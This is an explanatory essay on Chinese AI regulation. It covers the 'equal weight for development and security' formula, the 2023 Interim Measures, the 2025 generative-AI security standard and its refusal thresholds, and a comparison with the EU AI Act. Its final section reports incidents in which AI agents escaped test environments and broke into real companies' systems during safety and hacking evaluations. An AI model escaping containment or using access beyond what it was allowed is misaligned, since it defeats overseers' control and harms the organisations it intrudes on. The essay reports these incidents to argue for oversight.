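# Zuo Xiaodong on balancing development and security in Chinese AI governance

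## Who Zuo Xiaodong is and which rules the argument concerns

Zuo Xiaodong (左晓栋) is a Chinese specialist in cybersecurity policy. Zuo is associated with the view, shared by many Chinese officials and experts, that the state should promote artificial intelligence and guard against its dangers together, and that neither aim should automatically come first. In Chinese, this is 发展和安全并重, "equal weight for development and security".

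The same phrase appears in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (usually shortened to the Interim Measures), which have been in force since 15 August 2023. They are China's main regulation on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. The phrase is at least as much the government's as Zuo's, so it matters who said what and when.

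### Zuo's career and public statements

In 2017 the state-run newspaper China Daily quoted Zuo in a report on cybersecurity law and identified Zuo as vice-president of the China Information Security Research Institute. Zuo's current post is less certain, but it is most likely at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei.

It is also hard to establish whether Zuo has helped write AI rules. The preface to the national standard on the security of generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), lists its drafters by name. Zuo is not among them, and the University of Science and Technology of China is not among the forty or so drafting organisations. This is weak evidence that he had no role, because it concerns a single standard and an expert can advise a committee without being named in a preface.

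Zuo's only traceable dated statement is therefore the 2017 report, which came six years before China regulated generative AI. Zuo may well have published on AI in Chinese, but no dated article, interview or speech on the subject has been found so far. Giving development and security equal weight is therefore a position associated with Zuo, but not one that Zuo is documented as arguing for. The reasoning behind it has to come from other people and from the rules themselves.

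### How the Interim Measures came about

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting. It published a first version for comment on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after the release of ChatGPT. The law firm Zhong Lun gives 10 May as the deadline for comments in *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)* (2023).

The later dates come from the official order at the head of the final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). A CAC office meeting approved the measures on 23 May, thirteen days after comments closed. The order is dated 10 July and lists seven agency heads. CAC had issued the April draft alone, but by July the state economic planning commission, the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security, and the broadcasting regulator had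 agreed to the measures. The agencies released the text on 13 July, and it took effect on 15 August.

Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describe the final version as substantially revised after public feedback. It is not clear whether the main changes were made in the thirteen days before the CAC meeting or later, while the other six bodies were giving their consent. The title also changed from "Measures" in the April text to "Interim Measures" in the final version.

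Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers services that offer generated content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, and it allows separate rules to govern news publishing, film production and artistic creation. A few days before the measures took effect, Luo Fengying, a CAC official, told a Beijing conference that they were meant to promote generative AI and did not cover research and development or other applications such as autonomous driving, according to China Daily's *Experts stress generative AI security* (2023). Sarah Zhao, a lawyer writing for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, writes that China's earlier AI rules, including the Interim Measures, concentrated on content, algorithms and data, and offered little guidance on AI ethics, autonomous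 agents or human-like companions.

### The vocabulary of Article 3

Three formulas recur in Chinese arguments about AI regulation, and all of them stand in a single sentence, Article 3 of the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*.

Equal weight for development and security (发展和安全并重) is the principle that a rule should both promote a technology and guard against its dangers, with neither aim automatically taking priority. Article 3 pairs this principle with a commitment to combine innovation with governance by law. The article states a purpose but doesn't specify what an official should do when the two aims conflict, which leaves those cases to whoever applies it.

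Inclusive and prudent supervision (包容审慎监管) means giving a new technology room to develop while monitoring its risks and keeping the power to intervene. "Inclusive" is the standard translation, but it is slightly misleading because the Chinese word is closer to "tolerant" and does not refer to social inclusion.

Tiered supervision (分类分级监管) means sorting AI services by type and risk level, then setting duties to match. Article 3 commits the state to this method but does not list any tiers.

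The Chinese word for "security", 安全 (*anquan*), can mean either protection against attack or sabotage, or safety in the sense of preventing accidents. The drafters of the 2025 national standard used "security" in their English title. The English translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly uses "safety" instead, on the grounds that the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026). An English reader who takes "security" in "development and security" to be about hackers or military rivals will miss most of what Chinese regulators include in the term.

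An appendix to the standard gives a good idea of what they do put there. It lists 31 risks in training data and generated content:

| Group of risks | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content contrary to "core socialist values" | 8 | inciting subversion of state power, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets |
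| Violations of individual rights | 7 | harm to health, reputation or privacy |
| Failure in sensitive uses | 2 | inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure |

Political control of speech comes first on the list, but the word 安全 also covers concerns that a regulator in any country would recognise. Two people can both support giving development and security equal weight while thinking of quite different parts of this table.

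### Laws, measures and standards

China has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a layered system with general laws at the top, then administrative measures for particular technologies, then technical standards. Legal 500 calls the approach "small-incision" legislation because regulators write a narrow rule for one technology or risk, then move on to the next. This may change, since *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay on AI legislation in a Hong Kong journal, starts from the premise that China has committed to drafting a law.

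The National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its Standing Committee passes laws. Ministries and agencies issue measures, which rank below laws and may not contradict them, so Article 1 of the Interim Measures lists the laws they are based on: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Science and Technology Progress Law. An agency can write measures in a few months, as CAC did in 2023, and replace them almost as fast.

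A formula similar to "equal weight" has since entered the upper layer. On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law. *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, translates the changes. A new Article 3 requires cybersecurity work to "coordinate development and security", and a new Article 20 commits the state to supporting basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms. "Coordinate" is looser than "equal weight", because an official could coordinate two aims while consistently putting one ahead.

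Standards are the lowest and most specific layer. TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, proposed the 2025 standard on generative AI and administers it. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard on 25 April 2025, with effect from 1 November. The drafting organisations included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, so some of the companies subject to the standard helped write it.

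*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the Interim Measures as "relatively abstract". The standard makes them concrete with numerical thresholds. Before collecting training data, a provider must sample each source and reject it if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", which in practice means content carrying one of the first 29 risks in the table. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The recommended way to check this is to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for human review and at least another 1,000 for automated review.

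Under the same method, a model should decline at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to decline and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a general-purpose chatbot cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether. These thresholds are probably the closest the standard comes to quantifying the balance between caution and usefulness.

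The letters GB/T in the standard's reference number mark it as recommended, not compulsory. Its practical force comes from the Interim Measures, which provide for a security assessment in Article 17. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, says a 2024 TC260 document set a clear standard for that assessment, and the 2025 standard grew out of that document. Its drafters aimed it mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and meant it to support the filing and testing of those services. A company could in theory ignore a recommended standard, but it would then have to satisfy officials who use that standard as their reference. CSET questions how enforceable the stricter provisions are, given the fierce competition among Chinese companies and how quickly they release new models.

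### Expert commentaries

When CAC issues an important rule, it usually also publishes short signed articles under the heading 专家解读 ("expert commentary"). The writers tend to be professors or researchers at state-linked institutes, and they explain the rule's purpose and why it takes the form it does. A cybersecurity scholar with Zuo's background would most naturally address the Interim Measures in one of these commentaries.

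This kind of piece is hard to weigh as evidence. The author may believe every word, but CAC chooses the authors and the timing, and it is unlikely to run a piece that calls its new rule a mistake. Some of the authors have also advised on the rules they explain, so they know the official reasoning well, but their agreement is not independent support for the rule.

Another scholar, Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, both helps shape AI rules and explains them. She is among the named drafters of the 2025 standard. Geopolitechs, which recommends her article explaining a newly released rule on AI-generated content, describes her as an active contributor to the government's consultations on AI and the leader of a group of scholars who proposed a full AI law. Such an article is partly an insider's account, though that is no reason to doubt her sincerity.

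In the summer of 2023 the opinion site of Huanqiu, the Chinese-language Global Times newspaper, ran a similar column by three commentators, Li Aijun, Yao Jia and Ou Zhijian (2023), in *财经三人谈*. Li's part treats the healthy development of AI as the core goal of the Interim Measures, and reads the phrases in Article 3 as signs that the authorities mean to support the industry. Li also likens Article 14 to a safe harbour. The article requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Li infers that a provider that does not cross the line stays within the law, which is a substantive but generous legal reading. Li's broader point, that the measures are meant above all to help AI develop, is close to what Luo, the CAC official, told the Beijing conference that August.

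If a commentary by Zuo on the Interim Measures is found, its date and outlet will matter as much as its content. An objection Zuo raised between 11 April and 10 May 2023, while CAC was taking comments, would be far better evidence of Zuo's own judgement than praise on CAC's website after 13 July.

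## The case for equal weight and tiered supervision

Zuo's two dated statements after the 2017 report are not about AI. In 2021, he told China Daily that the US government had released a large number of false research reports on China's internet policy (Xing, 2021, *US reports on security paint false picture*). Trivium China's *CAC's supreme data security confidence* (2024) summarised an article Zuo co-wrote for CAC's magazine, which argued that China's system for securing cross-border data flows works and is superior.

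Trivium also calls Zuo one of the key architects of that system, so he is clearly more of an insider than the preface to the 2025 standard suggests. But the system is for data, and he might want the same approach for chatbots or a quite different one. The people on record arguing for equal weight in AI are other Chinese scientists and lawyers, some as recently as November 2026.

### The argument

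The case starts with an argument from Gong Ke, a well-known Chinese scientist and educator, who told Caixin (2026) that not developing is the greatest insecurity. Gong sees AI as social as well as technical, and thinks it is a mistake to demand absolute safety and halt development until it is achieved. Gong prefers agile governance, meaning rules that regulators can revise quickly, and wants engineers to build ethical principles into their designs.

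The other half of the argument concerns what happens when nobody guards against the dangers. Zou Xuegeng, a law professor not to be confused with Zuo, made this case in an article for the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, which Cowhig (2026) translated as *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law in Cybersecurity*. Criminals have used face-swapping and voice-cloning in telecoms and online fraud, and Zou fears that people will stop trusting what they see. People who expect AI to deceive them will presumably use it less, which would hurt the industry as well as the victims.

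On this account, development is a kind of security and also depends on security. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a symposium on whether China needs an AI law, Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe the two as dialectically unified and say the core aim of such a law is to give them equal weight.

Each half of the argument can be used to justify always putting one aim first. If failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, development wins every conflict because it also counts as security. By the same reasoning, security wins every conflict if insecurity destroys trust and, with it, the market. The argument gives a government good reason to care about both aims, but it doesn't show that they should have equal weight.

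Zeng Yi, who chairs the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, gets round this by arguing that development and safety do not conflict and need no balancing. He told Guangming Online (2026) that one can have both, unlike the fish and bear's paw in Mencius's saying, where a man who cannot have both must choose. Zeng cites research, including work by his own team, showing that developers can make a model highly safe with no real loss in its ability to solve problems.

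That may well be true of models, though Zeng gives no figures in the interview. It is much less obviously true of regulation, because a company that waits months for permission to launch is set back even if the safeguards don't weaken its model. Zeng's proposals don't depend on the claim. He wants the government to provide safety as a public service, by warning companies promptly about hidden dangers and helping to fix them. He also wants countries to notify one another of serious incidents so that each doesn't have to build its guardrails from scratch.

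In an April 2026 article for China Daily, Zhang Linghan defends China's practice of writing narrow rules as "small, fast and targeted". She argues that it lets regulators keep pace with the technology and refine their tools before a more comprehensive law arrives. Tiered supervision fits this approach well. An official can hardly give development and security equal weight in every case, but can be strict with a few services and leave the rest largely alone.

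### How the formula became law

The government was using the phrase throughout, so this reasoning isn't needed to explain where it came from. Zou traces the principle to the rules on "deep synthesis" (China's term for deepfakes and similar generated media), which took effect in January 2023, and to the Interim Measures that followed in July. In October 2023 China offered the same principle to other countries in its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of how it thinks governments should handle AI.

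The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, put AI into a statute. Besides the support for AI research and algorithms, the first paragraph of its Article 20 gives the state four tasks, in Cowhig's translation:

- build up infrastructure such as training data and computing power
- improve ethical norms
- strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and security supervision
- promote the application and sound development of AI

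Counting research support, three of the tasks promote the technology and two guard against its dangers. Zou reads the paragraph as treating AI neither as a danger to contain nor as a privileged field exempt from regulation. That reading is fair, but it would fit almost any AI law. The paragraph places no duty on companies and contains no test for cases where the tasks conflict. The courts are now supplying some of the missing detail. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes, including those over face-swapping and voice-cloning.

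The formula in Article 3 of the Interim Measures is also loose enough for people with quite different priorities to accept. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, and gave the technology's "healthy and orderly development" as the reason, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Gong's remark that not developing is the greatest insecurity came six weeks later.

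### How the tiers work

Although Article 3 names no tiers, Articles 2 and 17 in effect sort services into three groups.

Research and in-house use get the lightest treatment, since Article 2 excludes them. Duan and colleagues think this removes much of the compliance burden from model development and will reassure companies that had hesitated to use generative AI for their own office work. The China Project explains the exclusion in *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, saying that organisations will use the technology widely in-house and that treating such uses like public ones would only hinder adoption.

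Services open to the public form the next group. They must follow the content rules in Article 4, which largely overlap with the 2025 standard's list of risks.

The heaviest duties fall on services offered to the public that have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", roughly those that can sway opinion or get people to act together. Article 17 requires their providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, Xie and Zhao (2023), two more lawyers at Han Kun, call these the core regulatory requirements for generative AI.

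The Interim Measures don't define which services have that capacity. In 2018, CAC and the police ministry issued rules that list services such as forums, chat groups, short video and livestreaming, but the list ends with a catch-all for any service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can mobilise people. Chatbots are not on the list, but a cautious lawyer would assume that the catch-all includes them.

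Finer tiers are supposed to come from Article 16, which instructs the national authorities to write tiered rules or guidelines suited to the technology and to the sectors that use it. The article sets no deadline and doesn't specify the number of tiers or the criteria for separating them.

The heaviest tier depends on a system's influence over the public, which has some odd results. A medical chatbot could do great harm by giving patients dangerous advice, yet fall outside this tier because it doesn't sway public opinion. A chatbot for discussing current affairs could need an assessment even if it is accurate and harmless. The EU's risk tiers, by contrast, depend largely on what people use a system for.

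### One model inside a company and in public

Suppose an insurer in Shanghai installs a language model on its own servers, and its staff use it to summarise claims and draft letters. Because the insurer doesn't offer the model to the public, the Interim Measures do not apply under Article 2, and the insurer does not have to undergo an assessment or make a filing. The Personal Information Protection Law and the Data Security Law still apply, as they would without a model. If the model writes something politically forbidden in a draft that a clerk then deletes, the insurer has not broken the Interim Measures.

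The insurer then puts the same model in its customer app as a chatbot. This makes the insurer a provider, even though customers may ask much the same questions as the clerks did. The content rules in Article 4 and the correction duties in Article 14 apply to the chatbot's output.

It is harder to say whether Article 17 applies. A chatbot that discusses only insurance claims, with one customer at a time, doesn't look capable of mobilising anyone. But a chatbot built on a general-purpose model will often talk about politics if a customer steers it there, so the insurer's lawyers might well advise filing to be safe. The insurer would then need evidence that the model is secure, most obviously from the question bank and refusal tests in the 2025 standard. It could avoid some of this by restricting the chatbot to insurance, which would probably make the chatbot safer but less useful.

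Some cases fall between the two settings. If a clerk posts a letter that the model drafted without reading it, the model's output reaches the public, but it isn't clear that the insurer has offered anyone a generative AI service. It is also unclear whether ten thousand independent agents who sell the insurer's policies would count as "the public" if the insurer opened the tool to them. Article 22 counts a company that supplies a model through a programming interface as a provider, but it doesn't settle whether selling only to other businesses amounts to serving the public. The measures leave these questions to officials, whose answers determine whether a company faces the full set of duties or none.

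### Does security come first in practice?

Abiri and Huang argue in *A Red Flag* that political caution shaped the Interim Measures, including their outcome-based liability, which holds providers responsible for what their models produce. According to Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, the dilemma behind this caution is that generative AI threatens the Party's control of information, but AI is also a national priority. Mimi Zou and Lu Zhang, in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, also find that the measures concentrate on content security and that their aims are in tension.

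These critics' best evidence is that filing was, in practice, closer to a licence than a notification. Yin Ximing, a management scholar at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Gong Qian (2023), in *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*, that registration leaves companies free to innovate as long as they uphold trust and safety. The written rules support Yin's view, since the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which Article 17 borrows for its filing procedure, allow a provider to file up to ten working days after its service starts. But when eight companies and institutions, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, opened their models to the Chinese public in late August 2023, Asian Legal Business described them as the first batch to *pass* filing, which suggests that they needed approval.

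Businesses were acting cautiously even before the Interim Measures took effect. Xie and Zhao report that on 31 July 2023 a leading app-store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, telling developers that they lacked the necessary permits. The operator cited the deep-synthesis rules, so the removals are better evidence of the wider regulatory climate than of the Interim Measures' effects.

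Supporters can point to the exclusions in Article 2 and to the penalties. PwC China (2023) explains in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* that the final version of Article 21 dropped fines and the power to terminate a service. Where no existing law or administrative regulation sets a penalty, regulators first ask a provider to correct the problem, and they order a suspension only if it refuses or the breach is serious. But a provider that also breaks the Cybersecurity Law or the privacy law faces the penalties in those laws, and companies do get fined under these wider rules. In October 2026, China Law & Practice reported that a regulator had fined technology companies over the identification of AI-generated content and illegal collection of personal information.

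The speed of the first approvals also supports the supporters' case. Regulators approved eight providers within about two weeks of the measures taking effect, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to keep chatbots off the market. This is weaker evidence about how they treat small companies, which lack Baidu's legal resources.

Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, makes nearly the opposite criticism. In her view, China's AI rules offer the public little protection and mostly send the industry a strong pro-growth signal. That leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but regulation could fall behind, and there could be accidents or even disasters.

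Both sets of critics are probably right, because they mean different things by security. The state is strict about political content and fairly relaxed about much else that comes under 安全. *Progressive AI regulation*, an essay on Sina apparently also by Zhang Linghan, defends the system but more or less concedes this. It describes the Interim Measures as focused on services, particularly the security of their content, while leaving room for development at the level of the model. A single scale with development at one end and security at the other can't represent that arrangement. "Equal weight" might be a reasonable average of the strict and relaxed treatment, but that average would be little help to a person harmed by bad medical advice.

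The relative weight of development and security also changes over time. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, Kawashima (川島, 2025) describes a sharp turn towards innovation between the April 2023 draft and the July text. In *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, Jia and Wang (2023) note that the final rules came out a day after Premier Li Qiang had publicly encouraged the big technology companies. The timing suggests, though it can't prove, that economic need made development a higher priority in 2023. Chen's call for a risk-control system could be an early sign of a shift towards security.

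Zuo has no known reply to either criticism. CAC could answer much of both by publishing how many filings it rejects, on what grounds, and how long applicants wait. If nearly all rejections concerned political answers rather than privacy or dangerous advice, that would support the critics who see speech control as central. Tiered rules under Article 16 would also help, especially if they substantially eased the requirements for low-risk public services. The most informative case would be a commercially important model that failed only the political tests, because officials would have to choose between development and security, and outsiders could see which they chose.

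## The case against strict or early rules, and the contrast with the EU

No text has been found in which Zuo calls an AI rule too strict or premature, comments on the April 2023 draft, compares China with the EU, or responds to later events. He may have had views on these subjects, and CAC may have asked for them, but there is no evidence that he influenced the changes to the draft.

The case against strict rules has to come from other experts, and from what CAC itself decided to take out.

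### What changed between the draft and the final text

DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) gives the April text in English. The law firm Zhong Lun sets the Chinese draft beside the final version in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*. These are the main differences:

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Interim Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
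| Scope | developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | services offered to that public, with research and in-house use expressly excluded |
| Accuracy of output | content must be true and accurate | providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | providers must be able to guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | providers must take effective measures to improve data on the same four points |
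| Correcting a model | retrain or otherwise stop a repeat within three months | retrain or otherwise correct the model, with no deadline, and report to the authorities |
| Security assessment | all services to the public, before launch | only services that can sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Fine where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | none |

The accuracy rule was the least workable. A language model writes by predicting likely words, so it will sometimes state falsehoods however carefully its developer trains it. Read literally, the draft would have put every provider in breach the day it took effect, and officials would have had to choose which ones to pursue. It would also have prohibited chatbots from writing fiction.

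The data rule had a similar problem. Nobody can check every page in a collection large enough to train a language model. The four required qualities also conflict, since a collection with a wide range of opinions will contain plenty that is neither accurate nor objective.

The change in scope is harder to assess because the draft was ambiguous. It could be read as covering all development, or only development that led to a public service. Kawashima reads it broadly, as covering the development stage through to the service. On the narrower reading, the final text mostly made explicit what CAC had already meant.

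The final version is stricter than the draft in one respect, because it adds a duty to report illegal content to the authorities. Dropping the three-month deadline looks like a concession, though without a fixed period an official can demand a correction in a week or in six months.

The fine mattered least, because 100,000 yuan was then worth roughly 14,000 US dollars, a trivial sum for Baidu. It was low because Chinese ministries can set only small fines on their own authority, and a 2021 State Council notice generally caps these at 100,000 yuan. Termination of service, which the draft also allowed, would have been far more serious for a start-up, and CAC dropped that provision too.

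Zhong Lun concludes that the final duties are more restrained and that the state wants to give providers a safe but relaxed environment. Most of the table supports this. CAC eased duties that engineers could not meet, but it kept its political demands, including the duty to uphold "core socialist values".

In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng use public statements by companies and legal experts to infer what these groups probably told CAC during the comment period. Duan and colleagues also credit public feedback. Outside criticism therefore probably contributed to the changes, but this evidence doesn't show that any one adviser persuaded CAC.

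### When it makes sense to wait

The draft's problems suggest that regulators who act before they understand a technology tend to demand the wrong things, which is a more general argument against early rules. In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu, a governance scholar at Fudan University, makes the related point that the wider effects of many new things become clear only after perhaps ten years. Yao recommends that AI legislation proceed by "moving fast in small steps".

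This is an argument for early but modest rules that regulators expect to replace. The history of the accuracy duty supports it. In 2023 CAC replaced an impossible guarantee with a vague duty to take effective measures. Two years later the national standard on generative AI gave providers numerical thresholds to meet. Regulators could hardly have chosen sensible numbers in April 2023, when the big Chinese companies had not yet opened their chatbots to the general public.

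Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, describe how regulators of driverless cars and financial AI similarly started with local pilot projects and then turned what they had learned into national standards. A pilot limits the damage from a mistaken rule and shows regulators how the technology behaves on real roads or with real borrowers.

Another reason for restraint is the fear that security rules will overreach. In *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (2024), Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, two legal scholars in Chongqing, warn against "pan-securitisation" (泛安全化), or treating every problem as a security problem, which they say harms innovation. They propose setting a clear minimum level of security and adjusting the balance above it over time. The risk is real in China because the Chinese word for security covers so much.

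Waiting works only if the harm done in the meantime is small enough to repair and regulators come back to revise their rules. China's record on revising rules is mixed. Xie, Ren and Zhou, lawyers at Han Kun, survey the rules in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), from the recommendation-algorithm rules of 2022 to the 2026 measures on human-like companions, and conclude that the system has basically taken shape. Regulators have stayed active, but they have mostly added new rules, and the Interim Measures still have interim status after more than three years.

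Each new rule may be short, but companies have to follow all of them. An app with an AI companion that speaks in a synthetic voice and recommends videos would probably have to comply with the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI, labelling and human-like services. A small company might find one longer law easier to follow.

### How the EU AI Act differs

Chinese academics often present their country's approach as a middle way. In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (2025), Ling Bin and Ma Runyi of Peking University describe the EU's approach as paternalistic control and the American approach as that of a night watchman, who steps in only when something goes wrong. They find a "partner" style of supervision in China and Britain. Sun Jin and Pazilya Yusup make a similar comparison in *全球人工智能治理的立法观察* (2026), a report for a World Internet Conference programme. They describe the US as favouring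 flexible rules, the EU as having a strict risk-based framework, and China as giving development and security equal weight.

These labels are useful but flatter China. A company that cannot launch its chatbot until CAC accepts its filing might not think of CAC as a partner. The comparison can also leave the impression that tiered duties are a Chinese alternative to the European model, when the EU AI Act has tiers of its own:

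- It bans a few practices, such as social scoring.
- It places heavy duties on high-risk systems, including many that employers use to choose staff and banks use to judge creditworthiness.
- It requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and to label deepfakes.
- It leaves most other software, such as spam filters, almost untouched.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are heavier for the most powerful models.

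The German labour lawyer Wolfgang Däubler describes the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in *《欧盟人工智能法案》的背景、主要内容与评价* (2024), an article for a Chinese law journal. Companies must manage risks, control the quality of their data and keep extensive records. Däubler thinks this could be too much for small firms, and that vague provisions could make the law hard to apply. But he also describes protections that the Interim Measures lack. The Act may bar employers from using AI to analyse employees' emotions or predict whether they will commit crimes.

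China and the EU both grade duties by risk, but they judge risk by different criteria. If the Shanghai insurer from the earlier example operated in Munich, its duties would be almost reversed. If its staff used AI to price life insurance for individual customers, the EU Act would class the system as high-risk, even if no customer ever saw it. The Interim Measures would not cover that system because it is in-house. A public chatbot that only explained claims would need little more under the EU Act than a notice that it is a machine, while in China the insurer would have to follow the content rules and might have to file.

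The EU also differs from China in putting its main AI rules into a single law, with fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover for banned practices. China has several narrow measures, and the one on generative AI has no fine of its own. The EU Act also reaches well beyond Europe. Lin Ching-fu, a law professor in Taiwan, argues in *歐盟《人工智慧法》之制度設計、規範內涵與治理侷限* (2025) that it will shape how other countries write rules and standards, so some Chinese exporters will have to deal with both systems.

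Chinese regulators can also change a duty more easily than EU regulators can, though the difference is smaller than the usual contrast between fixed European law and adjustable Chinese rules suggests. The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without a new law, but it needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states to rewrite a duty or move its starting date. CAC could tighten its rules as fast as it softened the draft, which makes it hard for companies to plan.

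Other governments have tried to keep this kind of freedom. Kawashima notes that in autumn 2023 the United States withdrew proposals from two sets of international trade talks, partly to stay free to regulate AI at home.

### What the EU's postponement shows

The EU's delay of its own AI rules has since become the best example for critics of early rules. Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, one of its main reasons was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

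This is close to the failure that Chinese advocates of small steps warn about. Lawmakers fixed the duties and dates first and assumed the technical details would be ready in time. Companies that prepared early spent money to meet a deadline that then moved, which left them worse off than companies that bet on a delay. The next deadline will probably be less credible as a result.

The episode is much weaker evidence against the duties themselves, because the EU changed the timetable but kept the basic system of tiers. The postponement also harms people, though they are hard to identify. A job applicant whom a faulty screening program rejects, for example, must wait another sixteen months for the Act's high-risk protections. And the delay shows that the EU can adjust its law when it has to. But the EU made its correction after its rules took effect, which was more expensive and more embarrassing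 than China's main correction, which came before its own rules did.

### The case for a comprehensive Chinese law

Many Chinese legal scholars think that narrow rules are no longer enough. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei list five faults in the existing system: unclear aims, an incomplete structure, uncertainty over which body is in charge, rigid methods and too narrow a jurisdiction. They want a law with a general part for all AI and specific parts for particular uses, which would combine some of the EU's breadth with China's attention to individual technologies.

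The limits on ministries' powers strengthen the case for a general law. CAC cannot create a large fine by itself, rewrite copyright law, or decide who must compensate a patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice. Only the national legislature can settle such questions across every sector. A general law could also cover dangerous medical or financial systems, even those that do not influence public opinion.

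A comprehensive law need not be strict. In *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, Zhang and Yang present a scholars' draft that would allow developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases and would protect works that people make with AI's help. It also sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. Companies might well prefer this to the present uncertainty, though novelists whose books are used for training might not.

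The Zhang of this draft is Zhang Linghan, who has also defended China's narrow rules. The two views are compatible because the dispute is largely about when China will have learned enough to write a general law. Someone who supported small steps in 2023 could reasonably have come to favor a general law by 2026.

The government seems to think the time for legislation is close. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported in July that China intended to accelerate legislation. The news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* reported that the state economic planning agency repeated the promise on 3 November and said China would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Two days later, China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026) reported that experts at a forum in Wuzhen had called for stronger legal frameworks.

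It is still unclear what the law will contain. The legislature could pass a short, abstract statute and leave the details to the ministries, and companies might then notice little difference. It could also write in definitions that go out of date and take years to amend. That risk is the best remaining argument for caution, and the EU's experience makes it more persuasive.

### Severe risks during testing

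The most serious objection to waiting is that some harms can't be repaired afterwards. A regulator can change a rule after a chatbot gives a bad answer, but it may not get that chance after an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or the loss of control of a capable system. Angela Huyue Zhang's 2024 warning about accidents and disasters was largely a prediction, but more evidence is now available.

He Tao, an editor at the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes several incidents in *盖茨、奥尔特曼、马斯克，为何都在担忧这件事* (2026). In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its isolated test environment during a safety evaluation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, took control of some of its servers and read sensitive internal information. Google acknowledged that its Gemini model had broken into the systems of three real companies during a May test of its hacking ability. He Tao concludes that companies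 can no longer be left to regulate themselves, and wants mandatory safety requirements throughout research, use and later updates. He compares these requirements to a seat belt and says no one is asking for an emergency stop.

These incidents are a particular problem for the Interim Measures because both happened during testing, which the measures do not cover. If an agent escaped from a test at a Chinese laboratory, the authorities could use cybersecurity and criminal law to deal with the break-in, but the Interim Measures would not have required the laboratory to take any precautions. The exclusion relieved developers in 2023, but it now leaves some of the most dangerous points in a model's development outside the measures.

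A broad law would not necessarily fix this. The EU AI Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, although developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must notify the Commission and assess severe risks. A narrow Chinese rule could do more, and sooner, if it required developers to secure their test environments and report any escape from them.

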